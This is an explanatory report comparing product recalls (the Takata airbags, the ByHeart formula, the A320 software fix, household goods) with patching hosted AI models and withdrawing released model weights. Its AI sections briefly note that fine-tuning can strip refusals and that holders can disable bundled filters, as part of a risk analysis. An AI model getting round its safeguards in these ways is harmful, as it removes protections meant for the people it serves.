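# Recalling and Patching Physical Products, Hosted Software and Released AI Model Weights

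## What recalling, patching and withdrawing each require

Makers of cars, software and artificial intelligence (AI) models sometimes find a defect only after the product has reached its users. What they can do about it depends on where the copies are and who controls them. If a car's airbag may inflate without a crash, someone has to bring each car to a workshop. If an AI model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, gives dangerous answers while running on its maker's own servers, the maker can change it the same day. If the maker has published the model as a file that people run on their own computers, it can publish a better version and ask them to use it.

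A *recall* is an organised effort to return, repair, disable or destroy defective units that users already have. A *withdrawal* stops further supply of a product or access to it. A *patch* changes software to correct a fault without replacing the whole product, and a *rollback* returns a system to an earlier version after a faulty update. Legal usage varies. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Initiation of Voluntary Recalls Under 21 CFR Part 7, Subpart C* (2022) counts an on-the-spot repair as a recall and reserves "market withdrawal" for cases involving a minor violation or none.

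"Withdrawal" is the least clear of the four terms because its effect depends on whether users already have the product. If a carmaker stops selling a model, owners can keep driving the cars already sold. If a company stops serving an AI model that ran only on its own servers, all use ends because users never had a copy. If the company deletes a published model from a download site, new users have to find it elsewhere, but anyone who already has the file can keep using it.

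Correcting any product takes five steps: learning of the defect, identifying the affected units, reaching them, changing or disabling them, and verifying the result. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), from the US standards institute NIST, divides the handling of software flaws in much the same way. It adds that checking should continue, since a user may uninstall a patch or restore the old version from a backup. The middle steps depend on *traceability*, the ability to tell which units are affected, where they are and who holds them. For food, drugs and medical devices, FDA asks firms to prepare by marking products with codes that identify a defective batch and keeping records of where the batch went. Each buyer in the chain then has to warn its own buyers.

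### The airbag and the hosted model

No single party controls all five steps for an airbag. Makers find many faults through their own tests. Owners report others to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, whose staff look for trends in the complaints and can open an investigation. NHTSA's booklet for owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, describes a safety defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design or manufacture. Its examples include airbags that deploy when they should not. A fault confined to one badly assembled car is a matter for the warranty rather than a recall.

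A carmaker knows which cars it built with the faulty part but not who owns them now, so most makers buy registration data that originates with the states' motor-vehicle offices. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) explains that the maker must send each registered owner a letter by first-class mail within 60 days of reporting the defect to the agency, even if no remedy exists yet. First-class mail gives no confirmation that the letter arrived. The repair is free, but the owner has to take the car to a franchised dealer, which is independent of the maker. NHTSA can order the maker to send more letters but cannot force an owner to have the car fixed.

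The last step is at least documented, because makers report completed repairs to the regulator every quarter. These reports can be used to calculate a *completion rate*, the share of recalled units that have had the remedy, excluding those scrapped, stolen or exported. A defective airbag inflator has to be physically replaced, but the maker may be able to fix a fault in a car's software without a workshop visit by sending an *over-the-air update*, a software change delivered over a wireless network.

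A *hosted model* runs on servers its provider controls, and users send it text and get text back over a network. The provider can check its own logs for problems, knows which versions it is running, and doesn't have to contact users to fix or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capabilities, lists what a host can do after release: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke a user's access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. Users cannot decline any of these measures and may not notice them. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out that a model behind an interface can change without notice.

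The provider of a hosted model controls every step of a correction, from the first report to the final check, but the correction may still be inadequate. The provider can easily confirm that a new filter is running, but it is much harder to confirm that the model no longer gives the dangerous answer, however a user phrases the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, finds that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. Central control also means that a bad change reaches every user as quickly as a good one. The result is a *correlated failure*, in which many units fail together because they share one fault or one update.

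The provider also keeps its control only while no one else has a copy of the model. A thief who copied the weights would have everything that someone who downloads a published model has. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft was known as of December 2025.

### Weights, and why copies persist

An AI model of this kind is a very long calculation. It turns the user's words into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and turns the result back into words. The *weights* are the numbers inside the model that determine how it does this. Developers set them by training, in which they run vast amounts of example text through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. *Inference* is running the trained model on a new input. *Fine-tuning* is further training on additional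 data, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. It typically takes far less knowledge and computing power than training a model from scratch, according to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency.

*Released weights* are these numbers, published so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. They take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes at one byte each, which loses some precision. Either version fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Every copy is identical to the original, and making another requires some storage and an internet connection.

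Running the file costs more. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $200,000, though they also found that small models in the DeepSeek family could run on a personal computer. The expense keeps the largest models out of most homes, but it gives the maker no control over a copy, because the holder can buy or rent the chips from someone else. Inference requires the weights, a program to run them and a suitable machine. It doesn't require a connection to the maker, so every copy would still work if the maker went bankrupt. This independence appeals to hospitals that want to keep patient data on their premises and researchers who want to use the same version next year, but it also means that a defect lasts as long as someone keeps the file.

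The five steps are very different for a downloaded model that gives dangerous answers. Learning of the defect may be easier than with a hosted model, since outside researchers can examine the weights directly, but the maker can't see what people do with them. The maker can easily name the defective version but will struggle to find the copies, some of which people will have changed. A *derivative model*, made by altering or further training released weights, can carry the defect under another name. Developers have tried embedding fingerprints in a model so that its descendants can be traced. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) judge such signals harder to maintain once the weights are public.

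The maker of released weights has no register of owners to write to, either. It can post a warning and a corrected file, but each holder decides whether to switch. Makers can publish a filter alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable it. The same is presumably true of a routine that checks with the maker for updates. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models with released weights, warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get round their refusals, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add mitigations or revoke access. Because nobody can count the copies, the maker can neither locate them all nor verify that they have all been replaced.

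Correcting a released model also differs from recalling an airbag in what the holders want. Hardly any driver wants to keep a faulty airbag, but some holders of a model may well prefer the version that answers dangerous questions, and those are the people a correction most needs to reach.

Writers on the subject have agreed for some time that a company cannot take back model weights once it has released them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) called the release of weights irreversible, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, say that such models come with "no undo button". Tse and colleagues add that a company can publish a closed model later but cannot close a published one. Removing a model from a download site may still limit its use, though how much it does so in practice is an empirical question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*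 allows that removal is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, even though motivated ones can find the model elsewhere.

### Two cases in between

Software on a user's own machine falls between the hosted model and the downloaded one. The maker writes the patch, but the copy that needs it belongs to someone else. Souppaya and Scarfone distinguish distribution that the vendor controls, for instance from the cloud, from distribution that the user's organisation controls. When the organisation is in control, it may delay a patch for some time to test it, wait for a scheduled outage or deal with more urgent patches first. It may also decide against patching and instead isolate the machine, disable the vulnerable feature, uninstall the program or accept the risk. If a patch causes trouble, the organisation can often remove it and go back to the previous version. Automatic updates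 return much of this control to the maker, and moving to a hosted service returns nearly all of it.

People who use released weights need not run them on their own machines. In what Solaiman and colleagues call external or managed hosting, another organisation supplies the servers and runs the model for the user. Its customers are in much the same position as users of a hosted model, because the cloud company can filter, replace or switch off the model without their consent. The original maker can only ask the company to act. A dissatisfied customer can also download the weights and run them elsewhere, perhaps on rented servers, where the customer manages the copy and the cloud company only owns the machine. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to rely on commercial data centres, whose operators can receive takedown requests. There is no such operator to contact when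 a small model runs on a laptop.

| Setting | Who holds the copy | Who can change it | Can the holder refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider | The provider | The provider decides; users cannot refuse |
| Software on a user's machine | The user or the user's employer | The holder, with the maker's patch; the maker directly if updates are automatic | Usually, by delaying, blocking or removing the patch |
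| Car with a faulty airbag | The owner | A dealer, with the maker's remedy | Yes, by not bringing the car in |
| Released weights run by a cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company | Yes, though its customers cannot |
| Downloaded weight file | Anyone who has it | Anyone who has it | Yes, and the maker may never know |

The rows run roughly from the most control by the maker to the least, though the order in the middle is debatable. A carmaker has a remedy to offer and a regulator's backing, but may have to persuade millions of owners one by one. The maker of cloud-run weights has less authority but may have only a handful of companies to convince.

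The evidence on how well correction works in each setting is very uneven. Official repair records count what dealers fixed across whole fleets but don't explain why other owners stayed away. Case reports and surveys help explain this, but only for the products someone chose to study. Internet scans measure patching directly by detecting which software versions machines are running, though only on machines visible from outside. A post-mortem can follow one faulty update minute by minute, often in the words of the company that shipped it. Copies and derivatives of released weights on public sites prove that a model has survived, but they give only a lower bound on how widely, because private copies go uncounted. Experiments on built-in safeguards show which attacks failed, not that all attacks will fail. Calculations can compare an immediate push with a *staged rollout*, in which the maker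 releases an update to successively larger groups, starting with a small *canary group*, and checks for faults before each step. A natural measure for such comparisons is *exposure*, the number of defective units still in use, added up over the time they stay in use. The results are only as good as the assumptions about how fast people act. Legal texts establish what an authority may order, but only the other kinds of evidence can show whether anyone then brings in the car or deletes the file.

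## Official records of how many recalled products are fixed

The quarterly repair reports that carmakers file with NHTSA are among the fullest official figures on any kind of recall. For each recall, NHTSA turns them into a completion rate with a standard formula:

Completion rate = 100 × vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), "remedied" cars include those repaired, those a dealer inspected and found to need no work, and those returned to inventory. If a maker recalls 10,000 cars and later learns that 400 are scrapped, stolen or abroad, the completion rate is based on the other 9,600. If dealers repair 5,600 of those and find that another 160 need no work, the rate is 5,760 divided by 9,600, or 60%.

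Subtracting scrapped cars makes sense because they no longer endanger anyone. "Otherwise unavailable" is a vaguer category. Makers also report how many owners they could not reach, for example because the letter was returned, and NHTSA does not specify whether those cars are subtracted from the total. If they are, the calculation can leave out defective cars that people are still driving. NHTSA also cannot verify makers' figures for repairs or deductions.

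A combined rate for several recalls depends on how much each one counts. NHTSA gives the example of two Fiat Chrysler recalls from 2020, one of about 700 vehicles, where 100% were fixed, and one of about 3,000, where 86% were fixed. Together the company fixed about 3,280 of 3,700 vehicles, so the average weighted by size is 89%, while a simple average of the two rates is 93%. The choice can matter much more over a longer list, because more than a quarter of recalls involve fewer than 600 vehicles and the largest involved over five million.

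### Age, maker and delay

The 2025 study covered 3,297 recalls of light vehicles (cars, pickups, SUVs and minivans) that makers began between 2010 and 2022. NHTSA took each recall's completion rate from the fifth quarterly report after a remedy became available, or from an earlier report if the recall had already reached 100%. Some makers keep reporting for years, so a fixed cut-off makes recalls comparable. By that point, 61% of the vehicles recalled by major makers had received the remedy. The yearly figure ranged from 52% for recalls begun in 2015 to 69% for those begun in 2022.

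Completion averaged roughly 80% in recalls where a remedy was ready within 60 days and roughly 50% in those where it took a year. Owners in the second group had just as long to respond, because the five quarters start only when the remedy is ready. NHTSA suggests that some owners lose patience or interest after hearing that there is no repair yet. But late remedies may also be more common in recalls that would have had low completion anyway, such as very large ones involving old cars, and raw averages cannot separate the two explanations.

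NHTSA tested thirteen possible predictors of the completion rate, including the number of vehicles, the faulty component and whether the risk description contained words such as "fire" or "death". The three most useful were the age of the oldest vehicle, the maker and the delay before a remedy. A statistical model using only these three came within ten percentage points of the true rate for 61% of the recalls. NHTSA concludes that factors it has no data on also matter. It does not know, for instance, where owners live, what they earn or how dangerous they think the defect is.

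The differences between makers are large but hard to interpret. For recalls begun between 2018 and 2022, Subaru's completion rate averaged over 80% and BMW's 49%. NHTSA cautions against concluding that one company did a better job than another, since the companies recalled cars of different ages for different faults. Mercedes-Benz's rate rose from 24.5% for its 2019 recalls to 90.3% for its 2020 recalls, more likely because it was recalling different cars than because it had become so much better at recalls in a year.

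NHTSA's text and one of its tables disagree about how completion rates vary with vehicle age. The text says that rates fall as cars get older, because new cars return to franchised dealers for servicing and warranty work, while older ones change hands and go elsewhere. By that reasoning, recalls of the oldest cars should have the lowest rate. But in the table, which covers recalls begun between 2018 and 2022, the rate is 84.1% where the oldest vehicle was up to three years old, 34.2% where it was four to nine years old, and 62.6% where it was ten or more. NHTSA does not explain the discrepancy.

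A breakdown by model year fits the text better. Among 2021 recalls, the completion rate was 4.7% for those whose oldest vehicle was a 2000 model and 85.3% for those whose oldest was a 2022 model. But NHTSA prints two versions of this breakdown, and they disagree. For 2022 recalls whose oldest vehicle was a 2017 model, one version gives 72.8% and the other 86.0%. Makers also report only one total per recall, so a recall of 99,000 newer cars and 1,000 older ones counts as a recall of older cars. It seems safe to accept that newer cars are fixed at higher rates, but these tables are a poor guide to the size of the difference.

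### The 2026 figures

NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (March 2026) reports an average completion rate of 73.4% for vehicle recalls begun in 2024, up from 67.0% for 2023 and 61.5% for 2021. The 2024 figure is not directly comparable with the 61% in the earlier study because it covers a single year and every type of vehicle, including heavy trucks and school buses, while the earlier study covers thirteen years of light vehicles from major makers.

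The two figures may also weight recalls differently. The 61% counts every vehicle equally, so large recalls affect it most. NHTSA does not say how it calculated the 73.4%, but the figures for 2015 suggest that it counted every recall equally. The annual report gives an average of 63.9% for that year, and the earlier study gives 52%. Makers began many of the huge Takata airbag recalls in 2015, and these would lower an average weighted by vehicle far more than one that counts every recall equally. The different mix of vehicles could also explain part of the gap.

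The 2024 average will probably fall as more results come in. A recall normally counts only after it has five quarterly reports. If a maker announced a recall in late 2024 and had no remedy until late 2025, it could not have filed five reports by March 2026. The missing recalls are therefore more likely to have slow remedies, and recalls with slow remedies tend to have lower completion rates. NHTSA left recalls from the two most recent years out of its 2025 study because they had not yet matured.

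Rates for other products are lower. NHTSA's chart does not clearly match its figures to its labels, but the 73.4% must be for vehicles, because NHTSA gives that average for them elsewhere in the report. If the other 2024 figures follow the order of the labels, they are 12.3% for tyres, 25.4% for equipment and 57.3% for child seats. The child-seat rate varies widely and was 7.9% for 2021 recalls. Tyres and child seats together accounted for only 14 recalls in 2024, so a single campaign can change the average considerably. NHTSA attributes the gap mainly to registration, since states record who owns a car but not who owns a tyre.

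The annual report also covers how long owners had to wait for a remedy in vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025:

| Time until a final remedy | Share of recalls | Share of vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 months | 79% | 53% |
| 2 to 6 months | 15% | 26% |
| 6 to 12 months | 5% | 17% |
| More than 1 year | 1% | 4% |

A prompt remedy is available for 79% of recalls but only 53% of recalled vehicles, because larger recalls tend to take longer. Recalls with a remedy within two months involved about 22,000 vehicles on average, while those that took more than a year involved about 146,000. A maker can produce a few hundred replacement parts quickly but may need new production lines to make several million.

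### The Takata airbags

The largest vehicle recall in US history involved old cars, long delays and a shortage of parts. The Japanese supplier Takata made airbag inflators that used ammonium nitrate to generate gas. NHTSA's *Takata Recall Spotlight* attributes the danger to years of exposure to combined heat and humidity, which degrades the chemical until it burns with too much pressure. The metal inflator then bursts when the airbag deploys, even in a minor crash, and throws fragments at the people in the car.

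By November 2014, Takata's inflators had killed four people in the United States and one in Malaysia, and Honda and Toyota had each repaired less than 6% of their recalled cars, according to Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014). NHTSA had at first allowed makers to limit some recalls to certain regions, but that month it demanded nationwide recalls. Takata objected that this could lead to more deaths by worsening the shortage of parts. The objection had some merit, because an inflator fitted to a car in a cool, dry state could not go to a car in Florida. NHTSA later set up a coordinated programme, the first of its kind, which rationed parts by risk and gave priority to older cars in hot and humid places.

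Progress was still slow. By December 2016, automakers had replaced 12.5 million inflators, or about 18% of the 69 million they would eventually have to recall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Automakers need to expedite Takata air bag recalls affecting 42 million cars* (2016). Insurance Journal's *Only a Third of U.S. Vehicles with Defective Takata Air Bags Repaired* (2017) reported that the recalls' independent monitor, John Buretta, counted 20 million unrepaired vehicles out of 31.5 million by September 2017.

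Repair rates for some of the most dangerous cars then rose quickly. NHTSA reported that the rate for 2006 Ford Rangers under a "do not drive" warning rose from 6% to 82% between January and October 2018. Makers fixed another 7.5 million inflators across all models in 2019 and nearly 5 million in 2020. According to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021), they had by then repaired or "otherwise accounted for" about 50 million of the 67 million recalled inflators.

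The latest overall repair figures appear to conflict. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the completion rate at almost 80% in *Vehicle Safety* (2024). CarPro's *Takata Airbag Updates and Recall Guide* (2025) cited NHTSA data showing that makers had repaired 69% of the airbags. The two percentages may be based on different totals. Replacing 69% of 67 million inflators would mean about 46 million replacements. That is also about 80% of 58 million, the total left after subtracting 9 million inflators in cars that were scrapped, stolen or exported. GAO and CarPro don't show their calculations, so this is only a possible explanation.

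Millions of the airbags are still on the road under either figure. Carfax, a vehicle-history company, counted more than 5 million cars with defective Takata airbags in February 2026, according to Digital Dealer's *CARFAX* (2026). That month Fiat Chrysler told the owners of its remaining 225,000 unrepaired cars to stop driving them. It had already replaced more than 6.6 million inflators, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert*. Honda, whose cars were involved in most of the deaths, said in September 2024 that it had replaced or accounted for more than 95% of its recalled inflators.

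The Takata recalls had lower repair rates than other recalls at nearly every major maker in NHTSA's 2025 study, which covered only the first five quarters of repairs. At Mercedes-Benz, the rate was 12.2% for Takata recalls and 70.2% for others. But a report by the monitor's team, published by NHTSA, found that the Takata recalls had far outpaced other recalls of older vehicles. These findings are compatible because the Takata recalls included cars up to twenty years old and makers kept pursuing the owners long after the fifth quarter. Most recalls involve no such effort, so the eventual Takata rate is probably close to the best that makers can achieve with old cars and voluntary repairs.

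Repeated contact attempts did not reach every owner. In 2022 NHTSA confirmed a death in Kentucky in a 2002 Honda Accord. Honda had recalled the car in 2011 and tried more than 300 times to contact its owner, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022).

Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, the inflators had killed at least 28 people in the United States and injured more than 400. Honda and Toyota are recalling another 1.6 million vehicles because tests and simulations showed early signs of degradation in their inflators. These inflators contain a drying agent, unlike those in the millions of vehicles recalled before. None of them has ruptured, and every known US death involved an inflator without the drying agent. Toyota doesn't expect to have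 replacement parts until early 2027.

On 1 December 2026 Eric Green, the trustee of a compensation fund for Takata victims, asked US states and territories to require the repair before a car can have its registration renewed, pass an inspection or change owners. None is known to have done so, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026).

### Household goods

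The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates toys, appliances and most other consumer products. Its main measure of a recall is the correction rate, the share of recalled units that the firm has refunded, replaced or repaired. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives an overall rate of 65% for 865 closed cases, which appears slightly better than the rate for cars.

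Most of that success comes from goods that no consumer had bought. At a workshop in July 2017, the CPSC official Carol Cave broke the rate down by who held the product. Manufacturers, distributors and retailers had corrected most of their stock, but among units already with consumers the average was around 6%, according to CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts 2018* (2018). To see how a total of 65% can hide a figure so low, imagine a recall of 1,000 heaters, 700 of them still in warehouses and shops. The firm recovers 90% of those 700, which is 630. It hears from 6% of the 300 buyers, which is 18. The overall correction rate is 65%, yet 282 of the 300 heaters in people's homes remain uncorrected. (Cave dated the cases to fiscal years 2013 to 2016, while Williams has 2014 to 2016.)

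The rate among consumers rose with price, from 4% for products under $20 to about 32% for those costing $10,000 or more. One or two recalls could distort these averages. The rate for products costing between $1,000 and $4,999 was 15%, but it would have been about 33% if one recall of 1.6 million units were excluded. Personal care products had an unusually high rate of about 30%, largely because the category included two recalls of emergency alarms whose makers had contact details for the users. When a firm could notify virtually every buyer directly, the consumer rate was about 50%.

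The 6% probably understates how many consumers dealt with the hazard. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) criticizes the correction rate for leaving out people who throw the product away. Someone who hears that a toy from a fast-food meal is dangerous may well throw it away rather than send it back for a replacement. The recall has worked, but the CPSC records the toy as uncorrected. Many other units will have broken or gone to landfill before the recall began. Unlike NHTSA, the CPSC does not subtract discarded units from the total, so its 6% is not directly comparable with NHTSA's 61%.

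An older CPSC study of 32 recalls counted only the consumers believed to be still using the product, and found that about 25% of them contacted the firm. The study covered different recalls, and contacting the firm doesn't mean the product was repaired, but the result suggests that the denominator matters a lot and that the response among people actually at risk is well above 6%. The uncertainty is larger than for cars because no agency records when products such as toasters are scrapped.

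Other flaws make the rate look too high. When the remedy is a repair kit, the CPSC knows how many consumers asked for one but not how many installed it. Nancy Cowles of Kids In Danger, a child-safety group, pointed out at the workshop that a sample of closed cases over-represents successful recalls, because the CPSC tends to keep a case open when the response is poor. Cave replied that those cases would close eventually, but agreed that the ones still open might be the problem cases.

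Firms are supposed to send the CPSC a progress report every month, but GAO found that a quarter of them did so in fewer than half of the required months. In one case the agency received no update between June 2018 and April 2019. The next report usually included the missing numbers, so the gaps may affect the final totals less than they affect the CPSC's ability to notice a stalled recall.

### Repairs and injuries

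Even an accurate repair count would not measure how much harm a recall prevented, because both agencies count every unit equally, however dangerous it is. NHTSA does not grade recalls by severity, so a corrected tyre-pressure label counts as much as a replaced airbag. Unrepaired units may also be more dangerous than average. Takata inflators become more likely to explode with age, and the unrepaired cars are mostly old, so the last fifth of the airbags may well account for more than a fifth of the risk. The CPSC found a similar pattern among household goods, where products its staff had judged higher-risk had lower correction rates than those with little or no hazard.

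Recalls can instead be judged by counting injuries. A representative of the retailer Target told the CPSC workshop that her company considers a recall effective if no further incidents follow. Cowles objected that some recalls begin before anyone is hurt, so they would count as effective before any products were fixed. A child might also die from the product five or ten years later. Participants at an earlier CPSC meeting noted that injury data arrive late and often do not identify the exact model. Deaths from Takata airbags can also be confirmed years late. NHTSA confirmed the 28th US death in September 2024, after receiving new information from Honda, but the crash happened in Alabama in 2018 (Claims Journal, 2024). A rise in the count in a given year therefore does not mean the recall was failing that year.

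It is also hard to know how many people would have been hurt without the recall. An estimate would require knowing how likely a defective unit is to injure someone, which may change as it ages, and how much more it would have been used. Repair records don't contain either figure. Injuries may fall after a recall partly because owners drive less or retire old products, and they may appear to rise because reporting improves.

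A completion rate at a fixed cut-off also ignores when each repair was made. Suppose two makers each recall 100,000 cars and fix 60,000 of them within fifteen months. The first fixes all 60,000 on the first day, so 40,000 defective cars stay on the road for the whole period, an exposure of 600,000 car-months. The second fixes 4,000 a month, so it averages 70,000 defective cars on the road, an exposure of 1,050,000 car-months. Both would report a completion rate of 60%, although the second maker's exposure is 75% higher. NHTSA's quarterly reports contain enough detail to estimate exposure for a real recall once repairs begin, but the months before a remedy exists have to be added separately.

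## Case reports and surveys on tracing products and reaching owners

A completion rate shows how many cars remain unrepaired but not why. Some owners never heard about the recall, while others heard and did nothing. These groups call for different measures, since a more accurate address list helps only with the first and a free loan car only with the second. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness*, a web page for businesses, likewise treats notifying consumers and encouraging them to act as separate goals.

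### From the defective unit to its owner

Tracing a product takes two sets of records. The maker's production records show which units contain the faulty part or ingredient, and sales or registration records show who has them.

Data companies trace the owners of recalled cars by matching each car's unique vehicle identification number to state registration records, which carmakers buy. Some states collect several postal addresses, an email address and a phone number, while others hold a single address. NHTSA notes that when two sources disagree, the data company's software may be unable to determine which to use. For instance, a toll-road operator may have a newer address than the state's motor-vehicle office.

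Carmakers usually lose track of owners when they sell the car or move house. In older recalls, up to 30% of unrepaired cars change owner or address each year, according to NHTSA. At that rate, a list that nobody updated would be correct for 70% of the cars after one year and 49% after two. One carmaker in the Takata recalls found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notices. In a separate pilot, door-to-door canvassers found that nearly half of the registration details were wrong, mostly because of sales and moves. These figures probably overstate the problem for cars in general, because owners who are easy to reach tend to get their cars repaired and are then no longer counted.

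Makers also lose track of cars that owners have exported, left on private land or scrapped without paperwork. In the Takata recalls, they classified up to 30% of vehicles as unreachable. Some of those classifications may be wrong. State rules on scrapping differ, and one organisation told NHTSA that as many as half of the vehicles in transit were wrongly classified as unreachable. Makers may then stop looking for cars that people are still driving.

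Most medical devices sold in the United States carry a unique device identifier, a code that gives the maker and model and usually the lot or serial number. The code can identify a faulty implant precisely, but it can be traced to the patient only if the hospital has entered it in the patient's file. The FDA also orders makers of some implants, such as pacemakers, to track who has them.

Lot codes on food packages let firms trace a batch to the shop, but generally no further. The barcode a cashier scans is normally the same for every lot of a product, so a receipt shows that someone bought a can of infant formula but not which lot it came from.

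FDA's food traceability rule, issued in 2022, is meant to speed up tracing within the supply chain. Firms that handle certain foods, including leafy greens, soft cheeses and shell eggs, must record a lot code at each stage and give FDA the records within 24 hours of a request. The original compliance date was 20 January 2026. In 2025 FDA proposed moving it to 20 July 2028, and that November Congress directed the agency not to enforce the rule before that date. The rule does not cover infant formula, and it does not require shops to record which customer bought which lot.

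No state registers the owners of toasters or toys, so manufacturers have to trace them through other records. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop* (2017) reports that the agency's Blake Rose listed online and telephone orders, warranty registrations, requests for spare parts or service, and loyalty programmes. Retailers can also search purchases made with their store credit cards. Someone who pays cash and registers nothing leaves no name, and a loyalty card identifies the buyer but not a person who receives the product as a gift. Similarly, the log of a website that distributes model weights may record a download but not the copies made from it.

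### Infant formula that stayed on the shelves

On 7 November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) alerted FDA to 13 cases of infant botulism, a rare illness that can paralyse a baby, linked to ByHeart formula. ByHeart recalled two lots the next day and all its formula on 11 November. CDC's *Investigation Update* (2025) reports that parents had told investigators they also fed the sick babies other lots, so the first recall was too narrow. Lot codes could identify any batch investigators named, but nobody yet knew which batches were contaminated.

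FDA's investigation summary, *Clostridium botulinum/Infant Formula/Nov 2025*, reports that investigators traced five lots of formula, which 12 of the sick babies had drunk, to eight lots of milk powder and then to 33 lots of fluid milk. They could not establish how the bacteria got in. The summary gives a final count of 48 cases in 17 states. In December, before the investigation closed, Fortune (2025) had reported more than 50 cases in 19 states.

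After the recall, federal, state and local officials checked shops more than 4,000 times. According to FDA, they found recalled formula in over 175 locations across 36 states, in one case more than three weeks after the recall. If every check was at a different shop, about 4% of the shops checked still had it. This estimate is rough because officials may have visited some shops more than once and did not necessarily choose them at random. FDA received no reports of recalled formula on shelves after 26 November.

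In December FDA sent warning letters to Walmart, Target, Kroger and Albertsons about recalled ByHeart formula. FDA said that a Target store in New Hampshire sold the product on 16 November, five days after the full recall, even though the company had put an electronic block on it. Fortune also reported that recalled packs were on promotion at a discount. According to Food Safety News' *FDA warns retailers who failed to pull recalled ByHeart formula* (2025), FDA found that stock stayed out because some staff did not know about the recall, some were confused about which lots it covered, and some shelved new deliveries after the notice had arrived. The companies had 15 days to dispute these findings.

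The shelf stock was not hard to trace, because the retailers knew they sold ByHeart, and FDA says they had notice of the recall. The failure was inside the retailers, between receiving the notice and clearing the shelves. A large retailer can be easy to notify and still fail to reach its own staff. The recall first covered only two lots, which probably made this worse, since an employee who had checked the lot codes on 8 November had to learn three days later to clear the whole shelf.

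The store checks cannot show how many cans remained in people's homes. ByHeart had order records for families who bought from its website, but even they had to contact the company for a refund. Some said they first needed to provide a lot number, according to Consumer Reports. ByHeart initially refunded only two units per customer. It later covered all website purchases since 1 August, which still excluded some families who had stocked up earlier. Parents could throw the formula away without a refund, but those who had paid for several months' supply had a reason to hesitate.

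### Six thousand aircraft in three days

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, briefly pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and the rest of the flight was uneventful. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on, according to ARY News' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, attributed the weakness to a software update in an onboard computer. In the worst case, the computer could move the elevators, which control the aircraft's pitch, far enough to overload the structure.

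Airbus alerted airlines on 28 November, and EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify the computer before an affected aircraft's next flight. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which later replaced the emergency directive, repeats the general rule that no one may operate an aircraft without complying with the directives that apply to it.

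Mechanics fixed newer aircraft by essentially rolling back the recent update. This took a few hours at most and could be done between flights, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the modification, according to Airbus (2025). That is a completion rate above 98% after three days.

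The total comes from the company, but regulators' figures are consistent with a small job that airlines finished quickly. In the United States, the directive covered 2,007 aircraft, of which only about 550 had the configuration that might need work. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated three hours of labour per aircraft. The National (2025) reported that the United Arab Emirates' regulator confirmed on 30 November that the country's airlines had fully complied, with more than 100 aircraft affected.

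Finding the aircraft was easy because each has a serial number and a registration, and its operator keeps maintenance records of which computer and software it carries. The FAA could send its directive to all known US owners and operators. The operators also had mechanics to do the work, and they lost money while an aircraft sat idle.

Because the directive barred unrepaired aircraft from carrying passengers, exposure in flight fell almost to zero when it took effect, even before mechanics started work. A recalled car, by contrast, stays on the road until its owner visits a dealer. Although the correction was fast, affected aircraft had kept flying for the 29 days between the JetBlue incident and the alert, while the fault was being diagnosed.

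Comparing the two cases suggests that knowing who holds a product and having a legal ban are not enough. The formula retailers were also known, and selling contaminated food was already illegal. But an airline has to account for the condition of each aircraft before it flies. A supermarket handles thousands of products and may not learn that it missed a can until an inspector or customer picks it up.

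### Why owners delay

GAO's January 2024 report is the fullest review of why car owners do or don't respond to recalls. GAO reviewed ten years of studies and industry articles and interviewed 27 organisations, including eight carmakers. It identified five main factors. Some prevent a maker from finding the owner, some discourage owners who already know about the recall, and one is unrelated to the owner.

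| Factor | Effect on repairs | Where the obstacle lies |
|---|---|---|
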